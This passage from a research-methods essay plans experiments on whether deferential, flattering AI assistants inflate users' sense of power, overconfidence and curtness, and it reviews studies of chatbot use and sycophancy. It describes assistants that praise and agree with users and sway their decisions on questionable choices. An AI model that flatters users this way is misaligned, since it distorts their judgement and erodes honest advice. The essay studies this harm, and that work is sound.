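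Setting someone's pay may also make people feel responsible, and managers who see power as a responsibility take more advice, so researchers should not rely on the advice task alone to show that the experiment worked.

### How many people the experiment needs

Psychologists usually plan for 80% power, which in statistics means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, comparing two groups requires about

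people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The difference in harshness after a chat with a supposed AI was 0.24 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size, researchers need 2 × 7.84 / 0.0576, or about 272 people per group.

Testing whether agreement matters more when the user is in charge takes far more people. Suppose agreement raises confidence by 0.24 standard deviations among users who give orders but has no effect among those who take them. Subtracting one effect from the other combines the random error in four averages instead of two. This doubles the number of people needed per group to about 545, or 2,180 across the four AI groups.

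Even that may be too few participants. If agreement still had half its effect on people who take orders, the two effects would differ by only 0.12. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so the four groups would require about 8,700 participants.

A reasonable plan would assign 545 people to each of the four AI groups, 545 to work alone, and 272 to each of the two groups that judge other people's plans. The total of 3,269 participants is smaller than in the prisoner's dilemma experiments with bots. Detecting the main effects would take fewer people than detecting the interaction. With 1,090 people giving orders and 1,090 taking them, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between these groups.

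### Several weeks of use

Twenty minutes with an AI may be too short to create a habit or a lasting sense of power. A longer study could follow the design of the four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each of the nine groups had one version of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

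Participants in Fang and colleagues' chatbot study were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have been caused by the chatbot or by something else, such as the holidays. People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

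A trial of deference should include a group without AI and randomly assign everyone else to a deferential, neutral or challenging assistant. The deferential assistant would obey, agree with and praise its users, because the trial is meant to test whether these behaviors together have an effect over time. Participants should use their assistant for real work, such as writing to suppliers, as well as for personal advice. If researchers also want to study the effect of the amount of use, they should assign that at random too.

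More deference may not have a larger effect. Kirk and colleagues gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of an AI for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and people liked the moderately friendly ones best. On a 100-point scale, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Researchers who compared only a servile assistant with a neutral one might miss the level of deference that affects people most, and those who ran a trial for only a few days might mistake novelty for a lasting effect.

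Researchers should test people again some weeks after they stop using the assistant. A feeling of power that depends on obedience should fade quickly once the obedience stops, but a habit of curtness might last until other people object.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the reverse by taking AI away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Those who gave them up for two weeks became less lonely and interacted with more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from an AI.

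Two weeks after the ban ended, the same group also felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. We would expect the opposite if assistants gave their users a lasting sense of personal power. But the differences had not been significant at the end of the ban, and only 442 people answered the later survey. The ban also took away the assistant's useful work, so the study cannot isolate the effect of deference. A new version could instead switch people to a less deferential assistant.

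Zhao and colleagues lost 29% of their participants. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in all, to have 272 per group at the follow-up. They should also check whether more people leave the group with the challenging assistant. If the most conceited users quit because they dislike being contradicted, those who remain will look more modest even if the assistant has changed nobody.

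### Felt power from hour to hour

People's sense of power varies a lot during an ordinary week. Sabey, Rodell and Matta (2020), in *To and Fro*, cite an earlier finding that changes within each person accounted for nearly 58% of the variation in power. In their own study, employees filled in the sense-of-power questionnaire three times a day for ten workdays, and a coworker rated each employee's perspective-taking at the end of each day.

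A trial of AI could use the same method, with users reporting their sense of power several times a day, sometimes just after using the assistant and sometimes hours later. A coworker or partner who did not know which assistant the user had would rate how considerate the user was. These ratings could catch changes that users don't notice in themselves, but needing a second person makes recruitment harder. Of the 169 employees who registered for Sabey and colleagues' study, only 103 were in the final sample with a coworker.

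The study also complicates the hypothesis, because coworkers saw more perspective-taking on days when employees' sense of power varied more, even after controlling for its average level. If the café owner commands a chatbot in the morning and pleads with her landlord in the afternoon, the contrast might make her more aware of other people's positions. The finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason to record how much felt power varies as well as its level.

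Researchers can also vary power from day to day. Foulk, Lanaj and colleagues (2018), in *Heavy is the head that wears the crown*, prompted managers to feel powerful on some of ten consecutive workdays. The managers behaved more abusively on those days, though agreeable managers were less affected. The 116 managers came from fields such as engineering, medicine and banking, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why abusive bosses might actually feel bad about the way they act* (2017).

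Researchers could give the same user a deferential assistant on some days and a balanced one on others, then compare her behavior under the two. But a habit formed with one assistant could carry over to days with the other and hide the difference between their effects. This design is therefore better for studying a brief feeling of power than a slowly formed habit.

For studies of this kind, *Choice Matters More with Others* cites a benchmark of 150 people giving 30 reports each to detect correlations of 0.09 or more. That sample should be large enough to test whether users feel more powerful just after giving an AI orders, but it would be too small to compare groups that each use a different assistant throughout the trial, because more reports per person do not make up for having too few people in each group.

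### People who already have power

If a deferential assistant mainly relieves a feeling of powerlessness, it should affect a junior employee more than a manager who already decides other people's pay. If it adds to whatever power people have, it should affect both. Researchers could test this by recruiting people with and without authority over staff and randomly assigning people within each group to a deferential or a less deferential assistant.

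Studies should record participants' positions and how powerful they feel, since a manager can feel helpless. They should do this well before the experiment, so that the assistant cannot affect the answers. In *Social Power Increases Interoceptive Accuracy*, researchers measured participants' general sense of power two weeks before putting them in a high-power, low-power or neutral condition. Participants in the high-power condition were better at sensing signals from their own bodies than those in the other two conditions. People who generally felt more powerful were also better at it than those who felt less powerful.

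Managers also differ from junior staff in age, income and experience with AI, so random assignment can show that an assistant affects the two groups differently, but not that their power is the reason. Comparing the effects takes as many people as testing the interaction in the café experiment, or about 545 per group to detect a difference of 0.24. Recruiting over a thousand managers would be the most expensive part of the study.

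### Why mediation analysis cannot settle the question

Researchers often use mediation analysis to try to show how an effect works. For example, they might find that a deferential assistant makes users feel more powerful, and that users who feel more powerful are more overconfident. They then multiply the estimated sizes of these two relationships and treat the product as the part of the assistant's effect on overconfidence that felt power explains.

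As in the betting experiments, something else that rises with felt power could be responsible, and the analysis would give felt power the credit.

Suppose the assistant raises users' self-esteem by one point, and each point of self-esteem adds 0.2 points of overconfidence. People with higher self-esteem also report feeling more powerful, but this feeling has no effect on anything. If half of the variation in felt power within each group reflects self-esteem and the other half is random, a mediation analysis will show felt power explaining half of the assistant's effect on overconfidence, when it actually explains none.

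Adding self-esteem to the analysis would help only if researchers measured it well and no other factor had the same influence. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that 41% of the fall in satisfaction with other people came from the AI making users feel almost as understood as people did. That is a reasonable guess at the mechanism, but it depends on the same two conditions.

A stronger approach is to change felt power directly. Before the trivia questions, the researchers could remind half of the participants, chosen at random, who gave the orders and who took them. Earlier experiments found that power affected people only when it was on their minds. If felt power causes overconfidence, the reminder should increase overconfidence among people who gave orders, and either have no effect on those who took them or make them more cautious. The reminder contains no praise and no facts about the questions,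 so it should have little effect on participants' self-esteem or knowledge.

### Preregistration, outside help and debriefing

The café experiment has many outcomes, and some would probably look significant by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% even if the assistants have no effect. Before collecting data, researchers should publish their predictions for each group, their main outcomes, their rules for excluding people and the smallest effect they would consider important. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their studies but listed satisfaction with other people as an exploratory measure. A new trial should make it a main outcome to see whether the result holds.

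Participants may use another AI to answer the questions, which could invalidate a study of overconfidence because someone who looks up every answer will be both confident and right. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling people clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, recording keystrokes and including open-ended questions that check their attention. Researchers could also run part of the experiment in a laboratory. In the longer trial, they would have to check whether anyone in the group without AI was secretly using it.

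Excluding participants who break the study's rules can introduce a new bias. People assigned a challenging assistant may be more tempted to consult a friendlier one, so excluding those who do would leave an unusually patient group. The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned groups, including those who broke the rules.

Researchers also need to tell participants afterwards what their assistant was doing. This matters most in a trial over several weeks, when people may act on its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Just telling participants that the AI was sycophantic may not be enough, since warnings during a conversation did little to reduce its influence. Researchers could give each user a balanced reply on the most important topics they discussed, and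 check later whether the user still trusted the original advice. Before the trial, they should tell participants that the assistants differ in how much they agree with users, without saying who will get which.

### Results that would refute the hypothesis

Results could refute any of the three links in the hypothesis, starting with the claim that deference makes people feel powerful.

Suppose researchers decide that effects smaller than 0.15 standard deviations are too small to matter. In the café experiment, they would compare the 1,090 people who gave orders with the 545 who worked alone. If the two groups felt equally able to influence others, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.10 to 0.10 and exclude any effect that matters. If deciding someone's pay did raise felt power, the researchers could conclude that giving an AI orders for 20 minutes does not raise it enough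 to matter.

If users felt more powerful but were no more overconfident, no less open to advice and no worse at judging what others think, the feeling would be harmless, at least in the short term. This conclusion would hold only if control over pay had changed at least one of these outcomes.

The longer trial could find that users become demanding towards their assistant but that their coworkers notice no change in them after two months. That would count against the idea that the effects carry over to how users treat people, though it could not rule out effects that take years.

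Deferential assistants could still be harmful even if a study refuted the idea. If people grew just as overconfident when an agreeable AI gave them orders as when they gave it orders, its agreement would still be harming them. But that harm would not depend on the user having power, since a flattering boss can harm a powerless employee in the same way.
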